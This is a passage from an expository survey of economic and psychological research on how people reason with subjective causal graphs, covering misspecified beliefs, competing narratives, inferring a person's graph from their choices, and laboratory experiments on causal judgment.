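Let the two shocks be equally variable. Someone who knows money growth, the forecast and employment has two equally good estimates of inflation, namely money growth and employment + λ × forecast. The best prediction is their average. The private sector doesn't know employment when it makes its forecast. Because it thinks employment has nothing to do with money growth, it fills in the long-run average of zero:

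forecast = ½ × money growth + ½ × λ × forecast

Solving this gives

forecast = money growth / (2 − λ)

The correct forecast equals money growth. The private sector responds half as much as it should if λ is 0, and its forecast is correct if λ is 1. More generally, the denominator is 1 + τ(1 − λ), where τ is the variance of the inflation shock divided by that of the employment shock. Someone with the correct graph would not need these variances to make the forecast.

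When λ is 1, employment depends only on the forecast error and the second shock. If the forecast is right on average at every level of money growth, employment is independent of money growth, as the private sector believes. This belief would otherwise be false, but the private sector's own behavior makes it true. Spiegler concludes that reverse causality may be less of a problem for people who act on it than for the scientists who study them.

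This protection does not always hold. In the earlier example where inflation was either high or low, only unexpected inflation affected output, and the central bank could still exploit the private sector's mistake. A related mistake gets worse when the person has more influence. For example, a health authority may take the public's caution as given, although people become more careless when the authority does more. The authority then does too little, and the error grows with the strength of the public's response.

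In another case, recognizing one's own influence removes the harm. A parent thinks that time online damages a teenager's mental health, but in fact poor mental health leads to more time online. In Spiegler's model, the parent still acts correctly if they realize that their own restrictions affect time online. The parent's graph implies that, given the restrictions, time online is independent of the teenager's initial condition. This independence holds in equilibrium because each initial condition leads to a different level of restriction, so the condition can be inferred from the restrictions.

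### Badly chosen control variables

People who try to learn from data often compare like with like. For example, they may control for age by looking only at people of their own age. Spiegler (2025), in *Behavioral Causal Inference*, asks how much people can lose by controlling for the wrong variables when their own choices generate the data.

Suppose the 20% of children who like chess are also the only ones who are good at math, but playing chess has no effect on math ability. Parents value good math results at 1, and making a child play against their will has a disutility of 0.6. If only the children who like chess play it, playing is perfectly correlated with being good at math. A parent who takes this correlation as causal will make a reluctant child play. If all parents did so, the average loss would be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 per child.

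But when reluctant children start to play, the correlation weakens. In equilibrium, parents make one in six reluctant children play. The players then include everyone who likes chess, who are 20% of all children, and reluctant players, who are about 13% of all children, so 60% of players are good at math. The apparent benefit equals the cost of 0.6, and the average loss is only 0.08. Whatever the cost, the loss in this example can't exceed 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

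Now suppose different parents control for different variables, such as their country of origin or their own scientific background. The limit of 0.16 still holds if the sets of control variables are nested, meaning that of any two parents, one controls for everything the other does. Otherwise, the limit rises to 0.8.

The reason is clearest when everyone has the same tastes. Suppose coffee has no effect on health, age does, and nobody likes coffee. In Spiegler's model, people can adjust their behavior only to the variables they control for. Those who control for age find that coffee does nothing and don't drink it. Those who ignore age can't drink more coffee at some ages than at others. Coffee drinking is therefore unrelated to age, so comparing drinkers with non-drinkers gives the correct answer even without controlling for age. Spiegler proves that with nested controls and identical tastes,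 the loss in equilibrium is always zero.

If some people control only for age and others only for income, this argument fails. The first group's coffee drinking may vary with age, which misleads the second group, and the second group's may vary with income, which misleads the first. In the worst case, equilibrium then gives no protection. Nested controls are plausible when some people simply have better data than others, but less so when people get their information from separate social media circles or from experts in different fields.

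### Competing narratives

So far, each person has had a fixed graph. In *A Model of Competing Narratives*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2020) let people choose among several. A narrative is a causal graph that links a policy to its consequences, and people fit it to the long-run data. They then adopt the narrative and policy that together lead them to expect the highest payoff, even if another narrative fits the data better.

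The fiscal example shows how true and false narratives can coexist. Suppose many local governments learn from the same pooled records, with g = 3, and choose between two narratives. According to the true graph, policy doesn't affect growth, so expansion is best, with an expected payoff of 1 + 3/2 = 2.5. According to the chain, debt reduces growth, and austerity has an expected payoff of 3/(2 − q), where q is now the share of governments that expand.

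If every government expanded, austerity would appear to have a payoff of 3, and some governments would switch to the false graph. As more governments adopt austerity, its apparent payoff falls, reaching 2.5 when 20% have adopted it. In equilibrium, 80% of governments follow the true graph and expand, while the other 20% follow the false graph and cut spending.

Neither narrative can completely displace the other for any g above 2. The chain is a perfect graph, so its growth forecasts must be right on average. It can predict unusually high growth after one policy only by predicting low growth after the other, and the rarer the first policy is, the higher its predicted growth can be. When 20% of governments choose austerity, the chain implies an 83% chance of high growth after austerity and 42% after expansion. Competition from the true graph reduces the damage, since half of the governments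 would choose austerity if all of them believed the chain.

Evidence on whether people choose narratives this way is mixed. Angrisani, Samek and Serrano-Padial (2024), in *Competing Narratives in Action*, found support for it in the field. But in laboratory experiments, Ambuehl and Thysen (2024), in *Choosing between Causal Interpretations*, found that only some people choose the interpretation with the most attractive promise, while others choose cautiously or check how well each interpretation fits the data.

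A mixed population could still behave as the model predicts. Suppose half of the local governments test the narratives against the records and always follow the true one. Austerity will look attractive to the others until 20% of all governments have chosen it, so the overall split will still be 80 to 20. The governments that check the records would bring austerity below 20% only if they made up more than 80% of the population.

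## What choices reveal about a person's graph

In the fiscal example, 80% of governments expand whether or not half of them check the narratives against the records, so an observer who sees only the policies can't tell the two populations apart. Ellis and Thysen give a similar example of a firm that rarely hires minority workers. The firm may dislike them, or it may think that education determines productivity and see that minority applicants have less education. Scholarships for minority students might change its hiring in the second case but not in the first.

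An observer can learn more by watching how someone's choices change when the data change. Ellis and Thysen work out how much more.

### Choosing from different datasets

Suppose a doctor receives a dataset listing past patients' treatment, plaque, tangles and health. The doctor fits a fixed subjective graph to the data and uses it to predict the effect of intervening with each treatment. The doctor cares about only one variable, called the outcome. An observer supplies many different datasets and records how often the doctor chooses each treatment with each one. The doctor may sometimes make mistakes, but must choose the treatment with the highest predicted expected utility more often than any other.

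The observer doesn't know the graph, the outcome or the utility function, but Ellis and Thysen assume that the graph is perfect and that the action is an ancestor of the outcome. If the action weren't an ancestor of the outcome, the doctor would always be indifferent. To support the assumption that the graph is perfect, they cite experiments in which people prefer explanations with fewer unexplained variables. A perfect graph whose variables are all connected has only one variable without a cause.

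They prove that two such graphs lead to the same choices from every dataset if and only if, for the same outcome and utility function, they have the same confounders and the same minimal causal chains:

- **Confounder:** a variable with an arrow into the action and another arrow into a variable that the action also directly affects. This third variable must be the outcome or one of its ancestors.
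- **Minimal causal chain:** a series of arrows from the action, or from a confounder, to the outcome that can't be shortened because no arrow skips a step. After its starting point, it can't pass through the action or a confounder.

Ambuehl and colleagues call such graphs prediction-equivalent. One graph can have minimal chains of different lengths, so a minimal chain need not have the fewest arrows.

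### Different graphs, same choices

Suppose one doctor believes treatment → plaque → health and thinks that tangles are unrelated to all three. A second doctor believes a graph with these arrows:

- treatment → plaque
- plaque → health
- plaque → tangles
- tangles → health

Neither graph has a confounder, and the only minimal chain in both is treatment → plaque → health. The longer route through tangles is not minimal because an arrow runs directly from plaque to health.

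The second doctor considers two ways plaque affects health, but only their total matters for choosing a treatment. In the Alzheimer's table, both doctors find that 40% of patients with plaque are healthy. They will agree in any dataset, because summing over tangles always gives p(health | plaque).

These graphs have different skeletons, so they are not Markov equivalent. The first doctor must believe that plaque and tangles are independent, while the second can learn that they are correlated. Two graphs can therefore be prediction-equivalent without being Markov equivalent.

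People with Markov equivalent graphs can also make different choices. The two doctors agreed that treatment and tangles affect plaque, and that plaque and tangles affect health, but disagreed about whether treatment affects tangles or tangles affect treatment. Their graphs were Markov equivalent, yet they chose opposite treatments.

If the remaining arrow is tangles → treatment, tangles confound the treatment's effect on plaque, because they affect both the treatment and plaque. If it is treatment → tangles, there is no confounder. The minimal chains also differ, since only the second graph has the chain treatment → tangles → health and only the first has a chain that starts at tangles.

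Markov equivalence concerns the whole joint distribution, while prediction-equivalence concerns one variable after an intervention on another. If the action has no parents in either graph, Markov equivalent graphs always predict the same effects of that action, so they are also prediction-equivalent. In that case, we can learn less about a person's graph from their choices than from their full joint distribution.

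### Designing data to expose a graph

The observer can find the minimal chains by using datasets in which some variables are independent of all the others. If the doctor is indifferent between treatments in every dataset where plaque is independent of everything else, then every minimal chain from treatment to health includes plaque. If one chain runs through plaque and another through tangles, the doctor is indifferent only when both variables are independent of everything else.

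This method finds the variables in a chain but not always their order. Suppose one doctor believes treatment → plaque → tangles → health, and another believes treatment → tangles → plaque → health. Isolating any of these variables makes both doctors indifferent, so the method can't distinguish the two orders.

The observer can distinguish them with a dataset in which half of all patients have plaque, half are healthy, and the two are independent. Patients have tangles exactly when they are ill and have no plaque. One treatment nearly always leads to plaque, and the other almost never does.

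The first doctor sees that patients with plaque never have tangles, and that two thirds of patients without tangles are healthy. Half of the patients without plaque have tangles, and none of those are healthy. The first doctor therefore predicts that 2/3 of patients will be healthy after the treatment that causes plaque, and 1/3 after the other. The second doctor sees that plaque is unrelated to health and is indifferent. (In discussing this dataset, Ellis and Thysen write that the first doctor prefers less plaque, but the calculation gives the opposite.)

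Confounders require a different kind of dataset, in which the treatment is independent of everything except the suspected confounder. Suppose half of all patients received each of two treatments, half of each group have plaque, and patients are healthy exactly when they have no plaque. Tangles occur in 75% of patients who received treatment a and have no plaque, and in 25% of all other patients, so 37.5% of patients have tangles overall.

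A doctor who thinks tangles influenced the choice of treatment will adjust for them:

p_R(healthy | do(a)) = 3/8 × 3/4 + 5/8 × 1/4 ≈ 0.44

p_R(healthy | do(b)) = 3/8 × 1/2 + 5/8 × 1/2 = 0.50

This doctor prefers treatment b. A doctor who thinks the treatment affects tangles will expect 50% of patients to be healthy after either treatment. Some of these datasets rule out certain combinations of values. The model doesn't allow this, but the preferences stay the same if those combinations are very rare instead of impossible.

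A finite number of well-chosen datasets is enough to identify the chains and confounders. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, the 2025 version of the paper shows that one dataset can be enough if the observer already knows the utility function and exactly how choice frequencies depend on it.

### Testing people who produce their own data

The observer has less control if the data come from the person's own choices. Ellis and Thysen model this case as a personal equilibrium in which people choose better-looking actions more often:

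frequency of an action = exp(its predicted utility) / the sum of exp(predicted utility) over all available actions

This is the logit formula, a standard model of random choice. It gives every action a positive probability, so the data cover all of them. The observer knows the true effects of each action and varies which actions are available. The model assumes a perfect graph without confounders.

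For a doctor who believes treatment → plaque → health, the test has these conditions:

- The doctor chooses every available treatment with positive probability, and the ratio between the frequencies of any two treatments has an upper limit.
- The choices reveal a single minimal chain, from treatment through plaque to health.
- The doctor chooses two treatments equally often if they have the same effect on plaque, whatever else they do.
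- If two sets of available treatments lead to the same relationship between plaque and health in the data, the relative frequency of any two treatments is the same in both. If the relationships are similar, so are the relative frequencies.
- When treatment and health really are independent given plaque, the doctor follows the logit formula with correct predictions.

Ellis and Thysen prove that behavior fits the model if and only if it satisfies these conditions, and they extend the result to other graphs. An observer can apply the test without asking about beliefs.

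The model allows behavior that ordinary theories of random choice exclude. Suppose half of all patients recover, whichever of three treatments they receive. Treatment A always causes plaque, B causes it only in those who recover, and C causes it only in those who don't. Let recovery be worth 6.

If only A and B are available, everyone who recovers has plaque. The doctor therefore expects a 54% chance of recovery after A and 27% after B, and chooses B only 16% of the time. Adding C can remove the correlation between plaque and recovery. There is then an equilibrium in which all three treatments look equally good and the doctor chooses each a third of the time. The doctor now chooses B more often because C was added, which can't happen if people choose the best option according to tastes that vary randomly but don't depend on which options are available.

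When A and B are the only treatments, the doctor also has an illusion of control, because neither affects recovery. The underlying mistake is selection neglect, which means that the doctor ignores how their own choices shaped the data.

The model can also produce status quo bias. Suppose one treatment makes everyone healthy but always causes plaque. After the other treatment, half of all patients have plaque and are ill, and three quarters of the rest are healthy. A doctor who nearly always uses the second treatment will see that almost everyone with plaque is ill, and will avoid the first. A doctor who nearly always uses the first will see plaque as a sign of health and keep using that treatment. If health is worth 30, both habits are equilibria. Ellis and Thysen connect the first habit with congruence bias, the failure to test an alternative hypothesis.

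### Preferences over any intervention

In Ellis and Thysen's model, a person controls only one variable and cares about only one other, as an employee might control only their effort and care only about their pay. Two other approaches recover more of the person's graph by letting the person intervene on any variable.

Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, considers an agent who can set any combination of variables and then bet money on the rest. One variable directly causes another if changing the first alters the agent's bets on the second while interventions hold everything else fixed. These bets distinguish the two doctors who always chose the same treatments but disagreed about whether plaque affects tangles, because setting plaque will change only the second doctor's bets on tangles.

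Schenone assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, considers every combination of values possible and includes all common causes among the variables. Three axioms then guarantee that exactly one graph represents the agent's preferences:

- Causation never runs in a loop.
- A variable's direct causes remain informative about it, even when some of them are already known or fixed.
- If neither of two variables directly causes the other, they are independent once their direct causes are known.

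The graph omits arrows whose effects are zero in the agent's beliefs, which helps to make it unique.

These axioms do not imply the usual formula for do(x) without a fourth. The fourth axiom says that once the values of all of a variable's direct causes are known, it doesn't matter whether the agent observed them or set them. Without it, someone could have a causal graph but think that forcing a person to attend college changes how education affects earnings.

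In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) use an agent's preferences over interventions, including conditional ones such as removing plaque only if a patient has tangles. From these preferences they recover equations for how each variable depends on the others and on outside factors. They also recover the agent's utility function and probabilities for the outside factors.

Suppose a doctor is indifferent between removing a particular patient's plaque and removing it while also making the patient healthy. If the doctor cares about health, this shows that they expect removing the plaque to be enough to make the patient healthy. Halpern and Piermont give five axioms under which an observer can combine such comparisons into a causal model. For example, the agent must be certain of the model's equations, and setting a variable to the value it already has must change nothing.

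The equations are unique only if the agent cares about every variable, even when all the others are fixed. A doctor who cares only about health fails this condition, because they don't mind whether a patient has tangles if health is fixed. Schenone's bets avoid this problem by giving the agent a financial stake in any variable.

### From theorems to real data

Both approaches based on arbitrary interventions require too many choices to be practical. With four yes-or-no variables, an agent can set each one to yes, set it to no or leave it alone, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible interventions. With ten variables there are 59,049, even before adding bets or conditions. Many of these interventions are also impossible outside a thought experiment. Schenone intends the axioms as rules for an analyst's statistical model, not as a description of real people.

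Ellis and Thysen need only ordinary choices, but they assume that people fit their graphs to the data without error. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that people make mistakes when they do this, and that their choices tend to violate expected utility theory. An observer could therefore mistake a calculation error for a different causal belief.

Some of the artificial datasets also clearly contradict the graph that the observer is trying to identify, and a real doctor who saw them might abandon that graph. For these reasons, laboratory researchers have also asked people about their causal beliefs directly.

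## Experiments on how people reason with causal graphs

Psychologists usually test causal reasoning by describing a small graph to people and asking how likely one variable is given the others. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude from this research that people's judgments mostly move in the right direction when the evidence changes, but not far enough, although some errors are more systematic.

### Knowing the middle variable

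If someone believes the chain knob → flame → meat and can see the flame, the knob's position should not affect their prediction about the meat. Rehder (2014), in *Independence and dependence in human causal reasoning*, reported five experiments in which people violated this kind of independence:

- In a chain, participants thought the final effect was more likely if the first cause was present, even when they knew the state of the middle variable.
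- In a fork, they used one effect to predict the other, even when they knew the common cause.
- In a collider, they treated two independent causes as correlated.

Participants also made these errors with abstract variables, about which they had no outside knowledge. Rehder attributes the errors to a tendency to reason by association, and found that people sometimes reason this way even after careful thought.

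*Beyond Markov* compares two explanations of participants' judgments. One is that information leaks through a variable that should block it. The other, which fitted the judgments better, is that people favor cases in which all the variables are present or all are absent.

An example shows how this could produce the error in a fork. Suppose fitness and weight loss are independent among people who jog, and that 75% of joggers are fit and 75% lose weight. Of 16 joggers, nine are fit and lose weight, three are fit but don't lose weight, three lose weight but aren't fit, and one isn't fit and doesn't lose weight. Someone who counts the nine twice will think that 18 of the 21 joggers who lose weight are fit, or 86%, compared with 75% of those who don't lose weight.

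*A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (2025) uses a related model to explain when these errors appear and disappear. In this model, people imagine specific cases one after another. If people err because they consider too few cases, time pressure should make the errors worse. But according to Ambuehl and colleagues, time pressure does not seem to cause them.

Another concern is that people in Spiegler's model learn from data, while nearly all of these studies described the causal relations in words, as Rottman and Hastie (2015) point out in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?* Some studies have found fewer errors when participants learn the probabilities from experience, but the evidence is mixed.

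### The reply that people use a richer graph

Participants may be reasoning correctly about a graph with more variables than the experimenter's. Park and Sloman (2013) tested this in *Mechanistic beliefs determine adherence to the Markov property in causal reasoning* by changing how a common cause produces its two effects.

In one scenario, living in Africa leads people to wear sunglasses and long sleeves. Some participants learned that intense sunlight explains both. Others learned that sunlight explains the sunglasses, while the sleeves protect against malaria. If sunlight explains both, a person without long sleeves probably gets less sun, and so is less likely to wear sunglasses. In the malaria version, the lack of long sleeves is little evidence about how much sun the person gets.

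Participants' estimates of the chance of the first effect followed this pattern across several scenarios:

| Mechanisms | Cause present | Cause present, other effect absent | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| same | 75.8 | 66.5 | 9.3 |
| different | 75.1 | 72.0 | 3.1 |

The drop of 9.3 points looks like an error if the person's graph is sunglasses ← Africa → sleeves, but it is reasonable if the graph is Africa → sunlight, with arrows from sunlight to both sunglasses and sleeves. In the second graph, knowing where someone lives does not block the path sunglasses ← sunlight → sleeves.

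Philosophers have had a similar argument. According to Mayrhofer and Waldmann's *Agents and causes*, Hausman and Woodward answered Nancy Cartwright's counterexamples to the Markov condition by adding hidden variables.

This reply is too easy if researchers can add a hidden variable whenever a judgment looks wrong. Park and Sloman's version is more convincing because it predicts when the apparent errors will be large. It doesn't account as well for the remaining drop of 3.1 points, or for Rehder's results with abstract variables. Ambuehl and colleagues know of no widely accepted explanation for all the findings.

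The reply also creates a difficulty for economists. If people add their own variables to the graph an experimenter describes, the experimenter does not know their subjective graph R, and so can't use d-separation to work out what they must believe.

### Explaining away

People also tend to underuse the collider pattern. Morris and Larrick (1995) showed participants an essay supporting Fidel Castro. They explained that the writer had a 50% chance of being free to choose a side and was otherwise assigned one at random, with both sides equally likely.

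Suppose half of all writers favor Castro, and writers who are free to choose a side say what they think. A reader of a pro-Castro essay who doesn't know how the side was chosen should put the chance that its author favors Castro at 75%. This should fall to 50% once the reader learns that the side was assigned at random. Participants did become less confident that the author favored Castro when they learned about the assignment.

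Young children can reason this way too. In one task, certain objects activate a machine, and children first see several objects on it together. When they later see that one of these objects activates the machine alone, they become less sure that another one has any effect. But across studies, people do not always explain away, and when they do, they usually do so less than the probabilities justify.

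### Observed and chosen actions

Two people with equivalent graphs should agree about what an observed action reveals but may disagree about the effects of choosing it. Hagmayer and Sloman (2009) tested both predictions in the last of four experiments in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*. They described the same three variables as either a chain, with the action as the first cause, or a fork, with the action as one of the two effects.

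The patients who believed medicine → chemical → health and medicine ← chemical → health differ in the same way. Given the 16 observations, both should expect a high chemical level in 75% of the people they see taking the medicine. If they decide to take it themselves, the first should still put the probability of a high level at 75%, but the second should put it at the overall rate of 62.5%.

Hagmayer and Sloman asked participants about the variable in the chemical's position. When participants only observed the action, their answers were the same for the chain and the fork. When someone chose the action or was forced to take it, participants thought this variable was more likely to be present under the chain than under the fork. This supports the argument in *The causal psycho-logic of choice* (Sloman and Hagmayer, 2006) that people treat their own choices as interventions.

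The experiment is a direct test of equivalence because both graphs had the same variables. In similar experiments, some variables were hidden, so the graphs were not strictly Markov equivalent. Ambuehl and colleagues caution that most of the evidence that people think in causal graphs comes from hypothetical situations and tests only the direction of people's judgments. A person could get the direction right without calculating the probabilities correctly.

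### From cause to effect and back

Tversky and Kahneman (1980) found a case in which the direction of an arrow does affect predictions from observation. They asked whether it is more likely that a blue-eyed mother has a blue-eyed daughter, or that a blue-eyed girl has a blue-eyed mother. These probabilities are

p(daughter | mother) = p(both) / p(mother)

p(mother | daughter) = p(both) / p(daughter)

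If blue eyes are equally common in both generations, the probability that a child has blue eyes given that the parent does equals the probability that the parent has blue eyes given that the child does. The great majority of participants thought the first probability was higher. They also thought that a father's height predicts his son's height better than the son's predicts the father's.

Later research suggests this happens because people tend to forget other possible causes, such as the father's eye color, and become too confident when they reason from a cause to an effect. They do consider other causes when they reason from an effect to a cause. Ambuehl and colleagues report that large language models show the same asymmetry.

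Someone who thinks education raises salaries might be more confident in guessing a stranger's salary from their education than someone who believes the reverse, even if both have seen the same data. Such a difference is a problem for the theory because X → Y and Y → X should give the same fitted belief.

The bias doesn't always appear, however. In Hagmayer and Sloman's experiment, participants reasoned from cause to effect in the chain and from effect to cause in the fork, but their answers about observed actions were the same for both.

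### Finding the right graph

People's success at learning a graph varies widely. In an experiment by Lagnado and Sloman (2004), participants observed a system of three variables 50 times and then chose among five possible graphs. They did no better than chance, which would be 20% if all five were equally likely to be right. Participants in an experiment by Coenen and colleagues (2015) chose the correct graph 87% of the time.

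These figures are not directly comparable. Coenen and colleagues offered only two graphs, so guessing would succeed half the time, and they let participants intervene freely. Someone who sets a variable can see what changes afterward, whereas someone who only observes must compare frequencies across many cases. People also do better when they know the order of events, when effects are reliable, and when each effect has few causes.

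Learners seem to build a graph one link at a time. Fernbach and Sloman (2009) found that when people set X in the chain X → Y → Z and saw Y and Z respond, they often added a direct arrow X → Z. In theory, such an extra arrow does no harm if the person has enough data.

Researchers also disagree about how many graphs a person considers. In a model by Bramley and colleagues (2017), the learner has one graph in mind and makes small changes to it, relying mostly on recent evidence. The model fits the finding that people rarely switch to a very different graph. But in an experiment by Gershman (2017), people's predictions in new situations fitted a model in which the learner weighs several graphs at once.

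Whether people use more than one model may depend on how hard it is to calculate each model's predictions. Musolff and Zimmermann (2025) told participants that one of two models determined the outcome. Participants who had to work out the predictions themselves used only the more likely model, although they acknowledged that the other might be right.

### Rejecting a wrong graph

Learning a causal graph from scratch is harder than checking one that somebody else proposes. In *Choice with Competing Models*, Ambuehl and Thysen (2025) studied how 414 people in Zurich handled proposed models. Participants chose how much to invest by following one of two advisors. Each advisor had a causal model relating the investment, a bonus and two counters. The models came from different equivalence classes, so data could distinguish them.

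In one round, the choice was between these graphs:

- investment → first counter → bonus → second counter
- investment → second counter → bonus → first counter

Every pair of variables is correlated under both graphs, so simple correlations can't show which graph is wrong. But among cases with the same value of the second counter, investment and bonus stay correlated if the first graph is true, but not if the second is. Participants could choose from 18 charts, including the one that shows this correlation, and Ambuehl and Thysen gave no hints about which to open. In this round, 76% chose the correct model.

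In the 14 rounds with one correct model, the average participant chose it ten times, compared with the seven expected from guessing. Ambuehl and Thysen estimate that about 60% of participants consistently used the data to reject wrong models, apart from random mistakes in about one round in ten. Another 24% could detect only some kinds of error, and 17.5% made no consistent use of the data.

Tripling the stakes, to as much as $90, did not help participants reject wrong models. An estimated 65% consistently rejected them with low stakes and 57% with high stakes, a difference within the margin of error. This suggests that the others lacked the ability rather than the motivation.

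Participants succeeded without much statistical training. Only 54% could complete the phrase "Correlation does not…". They typically opened four charts per round and seldom looked at the one relating investment directly to the bonus. They seem to have checked whether a correlation existed where a model predicted one, without estimating how strong it was.

The charts made this easier by showing correlations without sampling error, so participants didn't have to estimate them from individual cases. The laboratory instructions also required everyone to open some charts, but in online pilots more than 80% of participants never looked at any. Many people may therefore be able to reject a wrong graph but still keep it because they don't check it against the data.

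The experiment also tested the assumption, used in theories of competing narratives, that people follow whichever model predicts the highest payoff. Only about 4% of participants did so when they could see the data, compared with about a third when Ambuehl and Thysen withheld the data and the models' structure. This share fell to a tenth when participants were shown what each choice would pay if the rival model were right. Some people therefore seem to follow the model with the higher predicted payoff because they overlook or misunderstand the risk, not out of preference.

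In an earlier experiment, Ambuehl and Thysen (2024) found that 23% of participants chose models for their complexity and 9% for their simplicity. They suggest that people may expect models with more links to fit any data, which is true only of complete graphs.

### Estimating how strong an effect is

A person with a fixed causal graph still has to estimate the frequencies that go into it. In an experiment by Ambuehl and Huang (2025), many participants perceived effects only a quarter as large as those in the data.

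People can also infer a causal effect from data that show no correlation. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients who took a drug recovered, and so did 16 of 20 who didn't take it. The recovery rate is 80% in both groups, but people shown such figures typically conclude that the drug works. Ng and colleagues (2026) found that participants spontaneously assumed the untreated patients had stronger immunity or milder illness. If so, equal recovery rates would mean that the drug helped. As in Park and Sloman's experiments, the judgment makes sense in a graph with an additional variable.

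A similar assumption may explain how people rate the strength of a cause. Suppose one drug raises the recovery rate from 0% to 25%, and another raises it from 50% to 75%. Both add 25 percentage points, so they are equally valuable to a patient who has to decide whether to pay for them. But people's ratings often follow a different measure:

strength = [p(effect | cause) − p(effect | no cause)] / [1 − p(effect | no cause)]

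This gives 0.25 for the first drug and 0.5 for the second, which cures half of those who would otherwise stay ill. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005) showed that the formula follows if people assume that causes combine as a noisy-OR. Let b be the chance that background causes produce recovery and q the chance that the drug does. A treated patient stays ill only if both fail, so

p(recovery | drug) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − q) = b + q(1 − b)

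Subtracting b and dividing by 1 − b gives q. It isn't known whether people also use this measure to make decisions or only to answer questions about "causal strength".

People can also form a false belief by combining two accurate ones, like the patient who believed medicine → chemical → health. In *Transitive reasoning distorts induction in causal chains*, von Sydow, Hagmayer and Meder (2016) studied how people judge data in which each link of a chain is positive but its ends are unrelated. Participants judged the relation between the ends partly from the links and partly from the direct evidence. The theory predicts a stronger form of this mistake, in which people ignore the direct evidence completely.

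### Acting on a wrong graph

Kendall and Charles (2022), in *Causal Narratives*, tested whether a causal story can change how people use the same data. Participants saw a table of three yes-or-no variables: an action, an intermediate variable and an outcome. Some also received an interpretation based on a chain or a collider. Their choices moved in the direction the interpretation supported, and those who saw two conflicting interpretations chose something in between.

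But each interpretation ended with an instruction to choose one action more often. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that these instructions had similar effects without any explanation of the data, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from the causal story. The stakes were also low, since a participant who made the worst choices lost only 33 cents.

People also construct their own causal models. In the revised version of their paper, Charles and Kendall (2025) attribute much of the variation in people's responses to these models. When participants studied a dataset and wrote advice for others, many mistook correlation for causation, and the advice misled both its writers and its readers.

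Controlling a variable may itself distort a person's causal graph. *Choice-induced Misspecified Mental Models*, the registration of a 2025 follow-up study, describes earlier evidence that people overestimate the effect of a variable they have controlled. Selective learning about that variable was not the main reason.

Ambuehl and Huang tested Spiegler's theory more directly, using the dieter's dilemma, in which the action has no effect on the outcome. They proved that only the chain action → intermediate variable → outcome can explain why someone thinks the action works. A person with this graph must also believe that the action makes no difference once the intermediate variable is fixed. Participants' beliefs did not meet this condition.

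Participants might instead have been unsure which graph was right and averaged the predictions of several graphs. In the medicine example, a patient who gives equal weight to the chain and the true graph will think the medicine raises the chance of good health by 3.3 percentage points, half as much as the chain alone implies.

Averaging over graphs allows more beliefs but still rules some out. For example, a patient might think the medicine helps even when something else keeps the chemical high. Given the 16 observations, no graph in which the medicine has no causes implies this belief, so no average of such graphs implies it either.

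Ambuehl and Huang asked participants about the effects of every possible intervention and compared the answers with the best-fitting average of graphs. The answers were about three times closer to this average than random answers were, but they violated the restrictions that any such average must satisfy. Causal graphs therefore explain part of what people believe and leave a substantial part unexplained.

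The theory also predicted the direction of changes in behavior reasonably well. When Ambuehl and Huang changed the environment so that personal equilibrium implied more frequent action, participants acted more often, but the increase was much smaller than predicted.

Weak perceptions of causal effects could help explain this. A dieter who perceived only a quarter of the supplement's apparent benefit would see a benefit of at most 12.5 percentage points instead of 50, and would refuse a supplement whose cost was equivalent to 25. Random choices also matter because they change how often people take the action, and so change the data from which everyone learns.

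Ambuehl and Huang (2026) registered a larger experiment, with a planned 1,080 participants, in *Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions*. Their *Analysis Plan for “Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions”* includes a comparison that could isolate the role of the wrong graph. Some participants face a process in which the action has no effect on the outcome. Others face a process in which the chain is true, and its probabilities are the ones that someone who believed in the chain would infer from the first process. If people simply fit the chain to what they see, the two groups should behave the same way.

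### Asking people for their graphs

Researchers can ask people for numbers, words or drawings. If they ask for the probability of each outcome after each intervention, they don't have to assume that the person has a causal graph. But the list of questions soon becomes too long, and the questions may draw attention to effects the person had never considered.

A drawing is quicker and looks like the theory's notation, but people may not mean by it what an economist would. Someone may leave out an arrow because they forgot it or thought the effect too small to mention, not because they believe there is no direct effect.

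Ambuehl and Huang compared the two methods, numerical questions and drawings, after participants had interacted with a system of three variables for 100 rounds. Participants' numerical answers predicted their choices well, but their drawings predicted neither their choices nor their numerical answers.

Tatlidil and colleagues (2025) also found that answers to a list of questions matched the true system more closely than drawings did, although their comparison relies on strong assumptions. They suggest that a list helps because it makes people consider every possible link. If so, part of the list's advantage comes from changing what people think about.

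Verbal accounts are closest to how people normally discuss causes, but researchers have to translate them into graphs. Andre and colleagues (2024) asked people what had caused a rise in inflation and had two assistants turn each answer into a graph. When one assistant drew a particular link, the other drew it 77% of the time. The two assistants' graphs were identical for 51% of the answers.

Many of these graphs were lists of causes, each with an arrow straight to inflation. When one assistant's graph contained an indirect effect, the other assistant's graph was identical only 21% of the time. Chains, the kind of graph that misleads the patient and the dieter, always contain an indirect effect, so the assistants agreed about them least often.
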